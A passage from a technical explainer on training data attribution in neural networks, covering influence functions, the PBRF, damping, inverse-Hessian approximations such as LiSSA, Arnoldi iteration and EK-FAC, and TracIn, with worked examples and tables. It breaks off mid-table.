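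The first three account for the difference between leave-one-out retraining and the PBRF, and the last two account for the difference between the PBRF and the computed score. In most of the networks tested, the first three were far larger than the last two. One exception was AlexNet, another image network, where the proximity gap was only 0.001 and the solver error was 0.013. In the transformer, the linearisation error was about a sixth of the proximity gap, so the near-perfect linearisation in image networks may not carry over to language models.

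They also compared the predicted changes in test loss with three kinds of actual change. These are the rank correlations on handwritten digits:

| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The scores match the PBRF far better than they match retraining. But the individual numbers are rough, because with 20 examples even unrelated rankings often have correlations of 0.2 or more in either direction. The examples were also random, so most of them probably had very little effect, whereas Basu and colleagues tested the most influential ones. The cold-start runs also trained for 50% longer than the original model, which adds changes unrelated to the missing example.

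### Is the PBRF what a user wants to know?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately approximate a different quantity, the PBRF, and so are not fragile. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws the general lesson that researchers should separate the quantity they want from the method they use to approximate it. This separation helps when comparing algorithms, because a better algorithm should come closer to the PBRF, but it doesn't show that the PBRF is worth knowing. The damped formula is the PBRF's first-order approximation by construction, so close agreement between them only confirms that the approximation holds for small changes.

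The PBRF seems to be enough for finding mislabelled data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of handwritten digits, then ranked every image by its effect on its own loss, as measured by the PBRF. Checking the top 20% of the list found more than 80% of the mislabelled images, and influence functions did similarly well. However, they compared these rankings only with checking images at random, and a simple ranking by loss might also have done well.

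Another of their experiments comes closer to actually removing an example. They continued training twice from the same parameters, once on all the data and once with one example left out, and took the difference between the results, which cancels most of the effect of the extra training. Across four datasets, the rank correlation between this difference and the influence scores was 0.52 to 0.75, compared with −0.14 to 0.57 for ordinary warm-start retraining. The scores therefore contain information about what happens when an example is left out of further training, even without an artificial penalty on how far the model moves.

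The PBRF is much less useful for finding out what a model would have been like if it had never seen a particular book, because that is a question about retraining from scratch. In the two-parameter model, retraining without the second example leaves the model unable to answer it, but the PBRF effect is exactly zero, like the influence score. The PBRF measures the effect an example still has on the trained model, and an example that the model has completely learned may no longer have any effect.

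### How damping changes the ranking

There is also no single PBRF, because each value of $\lambda$ defines a different one. If we write the gradients along the eigenvectors of $G$, with $g_k$ the curvature in direction $k$, the score is

$$\frac1n \sum_k \frac{q_k\, z_k}{g_k + \lambda}$$

where $q_k$ and $z_k$ are the components of the query's and the training example's gradients. In directions where the curvature is far above $\lambda$, damping makes little difference. Where it is far below, the formula behaves as if the curvature were $\lambda$.

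Suppose that the query's gradient is 1 in each of two directions, one with curvature 10 and the other with curvature 0.1. Example A has a gradient of 3 in the sharply curved direction only, and example B has a gradient of 1 in the flat direction only. Leaving out the factor $1/n$, their scores are:

| Damping | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
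| 100 | 0.027 | 0.010 |

A and B swap ranks at a damping of about 4.9. With heavy damping, A's score approaches three times B's, the ratio of their gradient dot products with the query. Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026) point out in *Steering by Influence* that as damping grows without limit, the score reduces to plain gradient similarity, which contains no curvature information.

Too little damping is also harmful. Bae and colleagues found that more damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors but widens the proximity gap. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the LDS often rises to a single peak as damping increases from zero, then falls. Tuning $\lambda$ to maximise the LDS amounts to choosing the version of the PBRF that best predicts retraining.

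The choice of damping affects some methods more than others. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) varied the damping from 0.005 to 0.1 on small image classifiers and compared the predicted effects of removing groups of training examples with the effects measured by retraining. The rank correlation between the two stayed nearly constant for the paper's own method, which accounts for interactions between the removed examples, but varied more for simpler methods.

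### Random seeds

Influence scores also depend on the random seed, because they are computed from the gradients and curvature of one trained model. *f-INE* (2025) found that scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all varied considerably when only the order of the training data changed. A ranking computed from one model may therefore reflect the particular training run as much as the data.

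Mlodozeniec and colleagues respond with a framework called distributional training data attribution. They treat a dataset as producing a distribution of possible trained models, and instead aim to predict how this distribution, not only its average, changes when the data change.

Influence functions can also be derived in this framework without assuming that the loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards. The derivation starts from unrolling, which follows a small change in the data through every update of a training run, and obtains influence functions as a limit of that calculation. Unlike the PBRF alone, this result gives a reason to expect the scores to reflect the effects of real training.

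It also suggests a more favourable interpretation of the near-zero correlations with cold-start retraining. Those tests compared a score from one run with the outcome of one other run, for examples whose effects were probably much smaller than the noise. A score could do badly on that test and still predict the average outcome over many runs. But the result holds only in a limit, so the accuracy of the scores for a particular network after a finite amount of training still needs testing.

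### Removing groups

Removing a group of training examples makes the effect easier to detect, but it also moves the model further from the point where the approximation holds. Bae and colleagues found that the linearisation error rose sharply as they removed more data, and the warm-start gap grew too.

Choi and colleagues measured how well summed influence scores predict the PBRF effect of removing a random group of training examples. They used 100 groups and 100 queries for each setting. They reported the rank correlation and $R^2$, which is 1 if the predicted changes match the PBRF changes exactly and 0 if they are no better than always guessing the average change.

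| Model | Data removed | Rank correlation | $R^2$ of summed scores | $R^2$ after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 30% | 0.984 | 0.862 | 0.945 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 10% | 0.997 | 0.978 | 0.995 |
| ResNet9, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.975 |

As in the earlier experiments on logistic regression, the sums put groups in nearly the right order but are less accurate about the size of the effects, partly because they leave out the curvature lost when the examples are removed. The correction in the last column splits each group into two clusters of examples with similar gradients, then adjusts how much each cluster contributes to account for the lost curvature. It is a version of the Newton step restricted to two directions, which reduces the computation needed.

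A group's summed score can be near zero because no member matters much or because large positive and negative scores cancel. When Choi and colleagues removed 1% of the data, groups whose members had more varied scores tended to have larger errors, with median rank correlations of 0.53 to 0.87 across the three models. When they removed 50%, the correlation almost disappeared.

A few examples can account for much of a group's effect. One group of 6,000 digits split into clusters of 5,997 and 3, which had opposite effects on several digit classes. Across all 100 groups of that size, leaving out the contribution of each group's smaller cluster lowered the median $R^2$ of the corrected predictions from 0.995 to 0.636.

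These figures are much higher than most of the correlations with retraining, but they measure agreement with the PBRF. Choi and colleagues also used damping of 0.01 to 0.3, at least ten times the 0.001 that Bae and colleagues used for their image networks. Heavier damping keeps the model closer to its starting point, so the linear approximation holds more easily. The results show that adding up scores works well for small movements around a trained model, but they don't show how well the same sums would predict a network retrained from scratch without the group.

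## Approximating the inverse Hessian

The damped influence score uses the inverse of a curvature matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. This matrix is impractically large even for a single layer of a large language model. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has a weight for each input-output pair, or about 67 million parameters. Its block of the curvature matrix has about 4.5 quadrillion entries, which would need about 18 petabytes at 32 bits each.

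Fortunately, we never need the inverse itself, only its product with the query's gradient. This inverse-Hessian-vector product has just one number per parameter, so for the example layer it takes up 268 megabytes. (Computing the training examples' gradients is a separate cost.)

### LiSSA

Multiplying a vector by the curvature matrix is much easier than inverting the matrix. The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in direction $v$. Software can compute it without writing out $H$, using a little more compute than a gradient requires. Products with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, $Gv$, can be computed without writing out $G$, using a similar amount of compute.

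LiSSA, the algorithm that Koh and Liang used, builds the inverse out of such products. It relies on the geometric series $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$, which also works for matrices. To approximate $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v$, it starts from $r_0 = v$ and repeats

$$r_j = v + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \lambda I)\big)\, r_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of $G$ from a small random batch of data. The number $\alpha$ must be small enough to stop the series from diverging, and $\alpha r_j$ approaches the answer as $j$ grows.

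LiSSA is slow when some directions curve much more sharply than others. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 10 and 0.1, and there is no damping. The sharp direction limits $\alpha$ to about 0.1, so the error in the flat direction shrinks by only 1% per step. The correct multiplier for the flat direction is 1/0.1 = 10. LiSSA takes about 460 steps to get within 1% of that value, and after 50 steps it has reached only 4. Stopping early therefore acts like extra damping, mostly in flat directions, as Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*.

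In real networks, accurate results often take thousands of steps, and LiSSA has to start again for every query.

### Arnoldi iteration

*Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) does the repeated multiplication once and reuses the result for every query. Its method, Arnoldi iteration, starts with a random vector $v$ and computes $Hv$, $H^2v$ and so on, usually for 200 steps. Each multiplication stretches the vector most along the directions of greatest curvature, so those directions soon dominate the sequence. At each step the algorithm subtracts any overlap with the earlier vectors, so each new vector adds a new direction.

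Restricted to the space spanned by these vectors, $H$ is a matrix with about 200 rows and columns, small enough to compute its eigenvalues and eigenvectors directly. The method keeps the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, often 10 to 100 of them. To score an example, it projects the query's and the example's gradients onto these eigenvectors, divides by the eigenvalues and takes the dot product.

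For a digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, setup took about six minutes. Scoring then took at most two seconds, compared with 4,900 seconds for LiSSA, even with only ten steps per example. For an image transformer with 300 million parameters, setup took 15 hours.

With curvatures of 10 and 0.1, Arnoldi iteration would keep the first direction and discard the second, even though the inverse multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that the method keeps the eigenvalues that matter least to the score. But when Schioppa and colleagues tried keeping the flattest directions instead, the results were worse. They suggest that noise may be the reason. If the estimate of $H$ contains random errors, the resulting variance in the answer grows with the inverse square of the curvature, so the flat directions can contribute the largest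 errors as well as the largest terms.

This partial curvature correction helped on one task but not on another. Schioppa and colleagues compared it with dot products of randomly compressed gradients, which ignore curvature. For finding mislabelled digits, average precision (out of 100) was 92.9 with the correction, computed by Arnoldi iteration, and 93.9 without it. For finding scrambled sentence pairs in translation data, it was 54.4 with the correction and 28.0 without it.

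They also filtered 100 million noisy German–English sentence pairs, keeping the 10% with the lowest influence on their own loss, and trained new translation models on those. On BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, the models scored 30.8 when the pairs were selected with Arnoldi iteration and 28.6 when they were selected with the dot products. Training without filtering gave a score of 17.8.

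### K-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the true curvature matrix with a simpler one that is easy to invert, which avoids multiplying by the true matrix many times. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced K-FAC in 2015 to speed up training.

K-FAC takes advantage of the form of a layer's gradient. A layer multiplies its inputs $a$ by a weight matrix $W$ to produce outputs $s = Wa$. The weight $W_{kj}$ affects the loss only through output $s_k$, in proportion to input $a_j$. If $\delta_k$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $s_k$, then the derivative with respect to the weight is $\delta_k a_j$. The gradient is therefore an outer product, a table of every $\delta$ multiplied by every $a$. For example, if $a = (1, 2)$ and $\delta = (3, -1)$, the gradient is

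$$\delta a^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ -1 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

For one token (a word or part of a word), the example layer's gradient has 67 million entries, but they all come from 4,096 inputs and 16,384 output derivatives.

For a language model with the usual loss, the Gauss-Newton Hessian is the average product of pairs of gradient entries, if we draw the labels from the model's own predictions instead of using the real next tokens. Each entry in the layer's block is thus an average of the form $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j \delta_k \delta_l]$. K-FAC assumes that the inputs are independent of the output derivatives, which lets it separate the two:

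$$\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j \delta_k \delta_l] \approx \mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]\;\mathbb{E}[\delta_k \delta_l]$$

Let $A$ be the matrix of averages $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$ and $S$ the matrix of averages $\mathbb{E}[\delta_k \delta_l]$. The whole block is then approximately the Kronecker product $A \otimes S$, which contains a copy of $S$ multiplied by each entry of $A$. Its inverse is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$. If we arrange the query's gradient for this layer as a matrix $V$ with the same shape as $W$, the inverse-Hessian-vector product is simply

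$$S^{-1}\, V A^{-1}$$

For the example layer, $A$ has 4,096 rows and $S$ has 16,384. Together they take up about 1.1 gigabytes instead of 18 petabytes, and each needs to be inverted only once for all queries.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight, and $a$ and $\delta$ are both 2 on half of the data and both 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average of $a^2\delta^2$, which is 8, but K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $\delta^2$ and gets $2 \times 2 = 4$. If $\delta$ is instead 0 where $a$ is 2, and 2 where $a$ is 0, the true curvature is 0 but K-FAC still gives 4.

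### EK-FAC

Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC), which Thomas George and colleagues introduced in 2018, also for training, fixes part of this error. Each eigenvector of $A \otimes S$ combines one eigenvector of $A$ with one of $S$, and its eigenvalue is the product of theirs. EK-FAC keeps these eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient along its eigenvector, measured on the data. In the single-weight example, this gives the correct values, 8 and 0. With more weights, the eigenvectors may also be wrong, and refitting the eigenvalues can't correct them.

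Damping is easy in this form, because adding $\lambda I$ to the matrix just adds $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ are the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, and $\Lambda$ holds the refitted eigenvalues in a table the shape of $V$, the damped product is

$$Q_S\left[\frac{Q_S^{\top} V Q_A}{\Lambda + \lambda}\right] Q_A^{\top}$$

where the division is entry by entry. The calculation rotates the query's gradient into the eigenvector directions, divides by the damped curvature, and rotates back.

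*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) adapted EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. One difficulty is that a layer applies the same weights to every token, so a text's gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each token. The curvature for a text of $T$ tokens would be $T$ times that for one token if the tokens' gradients were independent with an average of zero, and $T^2$ times if they were identical. For the 512-token texts in the experiments, these estimates differ by a factor of 512, and the correct multiplier probably varies from direction to direction. Grosse and colleagues computed $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, then refitted the eigenvalues using the full summed gradients. They set the damping in each layer to a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue.

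The storage is substantial but manageable. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, EK-FAC stores $M^2$ numbers for $Q_A$, $P^2$ for $Q_S$ and $MP$ for the eigenvalues. Dividing the total by the layer's $MP$ parameters gives

$$1 + \frac{P}{M} + \frac{M}{P}$$

For the example layer, that comes to $1 + 4 + 0.25 = 5.25$ times the parameters, or about 1.4 gigabytes at 32 bits. To save memory on the 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues also split $A$ and $S$ into two blocks each and ignored the entries outside those blocks. This would reduce the example layer's storage to about 3.1 times its parameters. On a smaller model, the split changed the scores only slightly.

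### Checking EK-FAC against the PBRF

Grosse and colleagues tested whether EK-FAC's scores match the PBRF, the response that damped influence functions approximate. They used a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and small networks trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and two regression datasets. For each task, they chose ten test examples and compared the EK-FAC scores of 500 random training examples with their PBRF effects.

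They ran a similar test on a language model with 810 million parameters, using five queries. Here they had to approximate the PBRF itself with many optimisation steps, because they could not be sure of finding the exact minimum.

EK-FAC and LiSSA correlated about equally well with the PBRF on every task, and both did better than gradient dot products. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries, even including the time to fit it, because LiSSA had to run separately for each query. This is good evidence that EK-FAC can replace LiSSA, at least up to 810 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues did not test whether either method predicts the effects of retraining.

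EK-FAC also found more texts on the relevant subject than gradient dot products did. Grosse and colleagues searched 100,000 training texts for the ones that most influenced the statement that the Consumer Price Index often measures inflation. EK-FAC's top result discussed inflation and the index, while the top result by dot product was about damaged cars. Relevant keywords appeared in 36 of the top 50 texts by EK-FAC and 10 of the top 50 by dot product. But a text can mention inflation without influencing the model's answer, so the correlations with the PBRF are stronger evidence.

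### Attention and interactions between layers

Grosse and colleagues computed scores only for the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and contain most of a transformer's parameters. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, along with the embeddings and normalisation layers. The scores therefore omit any influence through those parameters.

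EK-FAC can be extended to attention, but treating each weight matrix separately causes problems there. An attention head compares tokens using its query and key matrices, and the effect of each depends on the other. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the two as a single block when tracing the origins of individual heads.

K-FAC and EK-FAC also ignore curvature between different layers. A network with two weights, whose output is $w_2 w_1 x$, shows what this can do. Let both weights and the input be 1, and let the loss be half the squared error. Raising either weight by a small amount raises the output by the same amount, so the Gauss-Newton Hessian is

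$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If we treat the two layers separately, we lose the off-diagonal 1s. The curvature along (1, 1), the direction every gradient in this network follows, then appears to be 1 instead of 2. With little damping, this doubles the estimated effect of removing an example, because the change in each layer is enough to make the whole correction by itself.

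Some theory supports ignoring these interactions. In networks with one hidden layer and random weights, they become relatively small as the number of possible outputs grows, and language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens. But *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) found curvature between layers in four trained language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

### Does better curvature give better attribution?

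More accurate Hessians generally gave better influence scores in *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), even though influence functions involve many other approximations. The paper used networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian, trained on 1,617 tiny images of digits, and measured the LDS with about 5,000 retrained models for each setting. The exact Hessian generally did best, followed by the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the Gauss-Newton Hessian without interactions between layers, EK-FAC and finally K-FAC.

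They also measured how much each simplification contributed to the total error in the inverse and to the total loss of LDS. These are the results for an eight-layer network after 10 and 1,000 passes through the data:

| Simplification | Error, 10 passes | LDS lost, 10 passes | Error, 1,000 passes | LDS lost, 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | 0.04% | 5% |
| Ignoring interactions between layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
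| Using K-FAC's directions (EK-FAC) | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| Using K-FAC's eigenvalues as well | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

A simplification that adds little error can still lower the LDS substantially. After 1,000 passes, ignoring interactions between layers caused only 8% of the error but almost half of the drop in LDS. Early in training, most of the drop came from using the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which discards a term that is large while the model's predictions are still poor.

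These percentages may not carry over to language models. The networks were tiny and had no attention layers, and Hong and colleagues discarded every direction with a curvature below 0.0001 instead of using damping. The benefit of EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction is also less clear in language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found no clear improvement over K-FAC in models similar to GPT-2, although the correction required another pass through the data. They applied both methods to compressed gradients and checked whether the top-scoring texts contained a particular grammatical feature or fact, so their results aren't directly comparable with an LDS.

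Wang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that accuracy matters. Their method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC to speed up a LiSSA-style series. The first step can give the EK-FAC answer, and later steps correct it using the actual Gauss-Newton Hessian, including the interactions between layers. Suppose EK-FAC estimates the curvatures of 10 and 0.1 as 8 and 0.125. Dividing by these estimates leaves curvatures of 1.25 and 0.8. Because these are close together, five steps with $\alpha = 0.8$ bring the error below 1%, while LiSSA needs about 460.

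ASTRA took hundreds of steps, and its LDS was around 0.5 in many settings. On a convolutional network, averaging its scores over models trained with different seeds gave an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Wang and colleagues also found that good scores required the directions with low curvature, which Arnoldi iteration discards. This suggests that these directions are useful if a method can estimate them accurately enough.

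### Models trained in two stages

Most language models that people use are pretrained on a large body of text, then fine-tuned on a smaller dataset. The ordinary influence function assumes a single training objective, so it doesn't describe how a pretraining text affects the final model. If fine-tuning replaces the output layer, for example to turn a language model into a classifier, we can't compute the pretraining loss on the final model.

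Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*. They assume that fine-tuning leaves the parameters close to their pretrained values, and represent this with a penalty, so that the fine-tuned parameters $\theta^{\text{ft}}$ minimise

$$L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert\theta - \theta^{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$$

where $L_{\text{ft}}$ is the average fine-tuning loss and $\theta^{\text{pt}}$ are the pretrained parameters. Removing a pretraining text moves $\theta^{\text{pt}}$ by the usual amount, $\tfrac1n H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\nabla L(z_i;\theta^{\text{pt}})$. Differentiating the condition for the fine-tuning minimum shows how much of that shift reaches $\theta^{\text{ft}}$. The score is

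$$\frac{\rho}{n}\,\nabla L(q;\theta^{\text{ft}})^{\top}\big(H_{\text{ft}} + \rho I\big)^{-1} H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta^{\text{pt}})$$

(Bao and colleagues leave out the constant $\rho/n$, which doesn't affect the ranking.) They use EK-FAC to approximate both inverses.

In a direction where the fine-tuning loss has curvature $g$, a fraction $\rho/(g+\rho)$ of the shift remains. With $\rho = 1$, the whole shift remains where the loss is flat, and a tenth remains where the curvature is 9. Fine-tuning therefore reduces the effects of pretraining most in the directions that most affect the new task's loss.

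On Bao and colleagues' benchmark for tracing facts, this method did better than the single-stage score. MLP layers contributed proportionally more than attention layers, which gives some support for leaving attention out. The method's weak point is the penalty, which Bao and colleagues add afterwards and isn't part of ordinary fine-tuning. Grosse and colleagues point out that many parameter settings can fit a small fine-tuning dataset, so the result depends heavily on how the optimiser moves through them. A penalty on distance is only a rough model of that. The method also scores only texts that resemble the query, so it can miss influential texts that look unrelated.

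### Sampling instead of inverting

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates influence without the inverse Hessian. The method starts from the trained model and keeps updating it, adding random noise at each step, while a penalty pulls the parameters back towards their original values. This produces many slightly different models, and the method records each one's loss on the training example and on the query. The influence score is the covariance of the two losses across these models, which is positive if they tend to rise and fall together.

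The covariance contains the same inverse as the influence function. Near a minimum, the noise moves the parameters further in flat directions than in sharp ones. If the training loss is quadratic and the pull is weak, the random movements have covariance $\tfrac1n H^{-1}$. Each loss changes by approximately its gradient times the movement, so the covariance of the two losses is

$$\frac1n\,\nabla L(q;\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\theta)$$

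which is the influence score. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, with 5 as the query, the covariance for the 6 is 1.53, compared with an influence score of 1.5. The extra 0.03 comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the influence function ignores. The pull towards the original parameters plays the role of damping.

This approach works with any differentiable network, including its attention layers, and accounts for interactions between layers. When Kreer and colleagues tested it on a small image classifier, it had about the same LDS as EK-FAC but took around five times as long. On the largest Pythia language model they tried, with 2.8 billion parameters, sampling was about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, but they scored only 400 texts against 18 queries and did not check the scores by retraining. They did run that check on a fine-tuned Pythia model with 14 million parameters, and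 EK-FAC had the higher LDS.

The speed advantage also depends on scoring few texts. The Pythia comparison used 2,000 sampled models, so each text needed 2,000 forward passes, whereas EK-FAC can score a text against many queries with one gradient. Kreer and colleagues (ICLR 2026) listed the limits of their work as about 50 million tokens of data and models of about 3 billion parameters. They also don't yet know how best to choose the sampler's settings, such as the strength of the pull. These settings affect what the scores mean because they determine which nearby models are sampled.

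## TracIn: adding up an example's effect at each training step

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which scores a training example by how much the query's loss fell in the training steps that used it. Unlike influence functions, which start from a finished model, TracIn uses the training run that produced the model. It needs only gradients and saved checkpoints, and does not require inverting a curvature matrix.

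### The drop in loss at each step

Suppose that each training step uses a single example, $z_t$, to move the parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$. The idealised score of example $z_i$ adds up the drops in the query's loss over the steps where $z_i$ was the example in use:

$$\sum_{t:\,z_t = z_i} \big[L(q;\theta_t) - L(q;\theta_{t+1})\big]$$

The scores of all the training examples sum to the total fall in the query's loss. Each step belongs to exactly one example, so adding up the examples' scores is the same as adding up the drops at all $T$ steps:

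$$\big[L(q;\theta_0) - L(q;\theta_1)\big] + \big[L(q;\theta_1) - L(q;\theta_2)\big] + \dots + \big[L(q;\theta_{T-1}) - L(q;\theta_T)\big]$$

Every loss except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is $L(q;\theta_0) - L(q;\theta_T)$. Influence-function scores instead sum to zero at an exact minimum.

To calculate the idealised score, you have to know the query before training starts or save the model after every step. It also needs a separate step for each example. Pruthi and colleagues get round these problems with the same chain-rule approximation as influence functions, which multiplies the query's gradient by the movement of the parameters. Under plain gradient descent that movement is $-\eta_t \nabla L(z_t;\theta_t)$, so

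$$L(q;\theta_t) - L(q;\theta_{t+1}) \;\approx\; \eta_t\, \nabla L(q;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_t;\theta_t)$$

At each training step, TracIn approximates how much a training example reduces the loss on the query by multiplying the dot product of their loss gradients by the learning rate. The result is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions. The approximation error shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

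We can check the approximation on a model with one parameter, again using half the squared error as the loss. The parameter starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the query is the number 5. The model trains on 6, then on 2.

| Trained on | Parameter | Query's loss | Actual drop | First-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 → 0.6 | 12.5 → 9.68 | 2.82 | 0.1 × (−5) × (−6) = 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 → 0.74 | 9.68 → 9.07 | 0.606 | 0.1 × (−4.4) × (−1.4) = 0.616 |

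The actual drops sum to 3.43, the total fall in loss, while the first-order scores sum to 3.62. Both scores are too high because the query's loss is a parabola that flattens as the parameter approaches 5. The first error is larger because the first step was longer.

Here the 2 helps the query, but it had a negative influence score for the same query in the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. That model had already reached 3, so the 2 was pulling it away from 5. In the TracIn example, the model is still at 0.6 when it trains on the 2, so moving towards 2 also brings it closer to 5. TracIn can therefore give an example a positive score for helping early in training, even if that example would make the finished model worse on the query.

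An example's effect also depends on the order of training. If the model had trained on the 2 first, that step would have lowered the query's loss by 0.98 instead of 0.606.

### Batches and checkpoints

In practice each step uses a batch of examples, and there is no obvious way to divide the actual drop in loss among them. Sharing it equally would give helpful and harmful examples the same credit, as Hammoudeh and Lowd point out. The first-order approximation avoids this problem, because the batch gradient is an average and the dot product splits into one term per example. An example in a batch of size $b$ gets

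$$\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\nabla L(q;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z_i;\theta_t)$$

If the 6 and the 2 had shared the first batch, they would have scored 1.5 and 0.5. The parameter would have moved to 0.4 and the query's loss would have dropped by 1.92, close to the two scores' sum of 2. This split works only if the step is short enough that interactions within the batch are negligible.

This still requires the parameters at every step. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only $k$ saved checkpoints:

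$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(q;\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla L(z;\theta_{t_i})$$

The checkpoint approximation assumes that training uses each example exactly once between checkpoints and keeps the learning rate constant. It also uses the parameters at the next checkpoint in place of those the model had when it was trained on the example. With a single checkpoint at the end of the two-step run, the 6 scores 2.24 instead of 3.0 and the 2 scores 0.54 instead of 0.616. The scores are lower because the model has by then learned some of what it can from the two examples.

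However, using checkpoints reduces the effect of data order on the scores. Two identical examples usually land in different batches, and Hammoudeh and Lowd note that their step-by-step scores can differ by several orders of magnitude. TracInCP evaluates both at the same checkpoints, so they get the same score. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an improvement, since a different run would have visited the data in a different order.

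TracInCP can also score a text that was never in the training data. The score then estimates how much the query's loss would have fallen if the model had trained on the text at each checkpoint. A high score is therefore not evidence that the model was trained on the text.

### Finding wrong labels

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn mainly by searching for mislabelled images. They changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, giving each the wrong class that an earlier model had scored highest, and trained a 56-layer ResNet on the altered data. They then ranked the images by self-influence, using each image as its own query, as Koh and Liang had done with emails.

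The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Influence functions and representer points, a method based on the last layer's inputs, found less than 50% in the first fifth of theirs. Correcting the labels found by TracIn also raised test accuracy more than correcting those found by the other two methods. Weighting the checkpoints equally, instead of by learning rate, gave similar results.

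The comparison put influence functions at a disadvantage. Both methods used only the last layer, but influence functions used only the final model, while TracIn used checkpoints from throughout training. By the end of training, the network fitted 99.6% of its training images, including most of the wrong labels, so the final model's gradients may have contained little information about which labels were wrong. TracIn also outperformed the other methods on a smaller network for handwritten digits. There, both TracIn and influence functions used all the parameters, although influence functions relied on a noisy approximation.

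Finding wrong labels does not test whether TracIn can predict the effect of removing an example. For self-influence, the two gradients in each dot product are the same, so the score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \lVert\nabla L(z;\theta_{t_i})\rVert^2$$

which measures how hard the example pulled on the parameters at each checkpoint. Mislabelled examples pull hard, but an ordinary score also depends on how one example's gradient lines up with another's, and this test never compares two different examples. A method could find every wrong label and still be useless for explaining the model's other outputs.

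Two further experiments on the digits checked the approximations directly. In one, the first-order estimate of the change in loss had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change, over many training steps and 100 test images. This supports treating each step as small enough for a first-order estimate, at least for a network with 240,000 parameters, but it also does not show the effect of removing an example from training.

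The other experiment compared TracInCP with the step-by-step scores. A single checkpoint from the middle of training matched those scores better than the last checkpoint did, and adding checkpoints improved the match. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling quickly were more useful than the same number spaced evenly. Once the model has converged, the gradients are tiny and add little to the sum. On CIFAR-10, the 30th checkpoint identified more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the 150th identified more mislabelled trucks.

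### Is removal the right question?

Pruthi and colleagues argue that removing an example is the wrong test when the data contain copies or near-copies, since deleting one of them probably has no effect. TracIn credits each copy with the drop in loss when the model trained on it, so repeated examples still count in the scores.

That makes TracIn useful for describing how a model came to learn something, but less useful for deciding which examples to delete. If one example had been missing, the model might have learned the same thing from the next one. TracIn also doesn't account for how a change at one training step affects later steps.

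Yeh, Taly and colleagues did test removal in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), which shares two authors with the original paper. They deleted the examples with the highest or lowest scores for a query, retrained the model several times, and measured the average change in its output for the correct class. They preferred this test to finding wrong labels because it is closer to the meaning of influence.

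### Which layers to use

The removal tests showed that the choice of layers matters a great deal. Researchers often compute gradients only for the last layer to save time. Yeh and colleagues compared the layers of a small network that sorts news articles by topic:

| Layer used for the scores | Average similarity of two examples' gradients | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
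|---|---|---|---|
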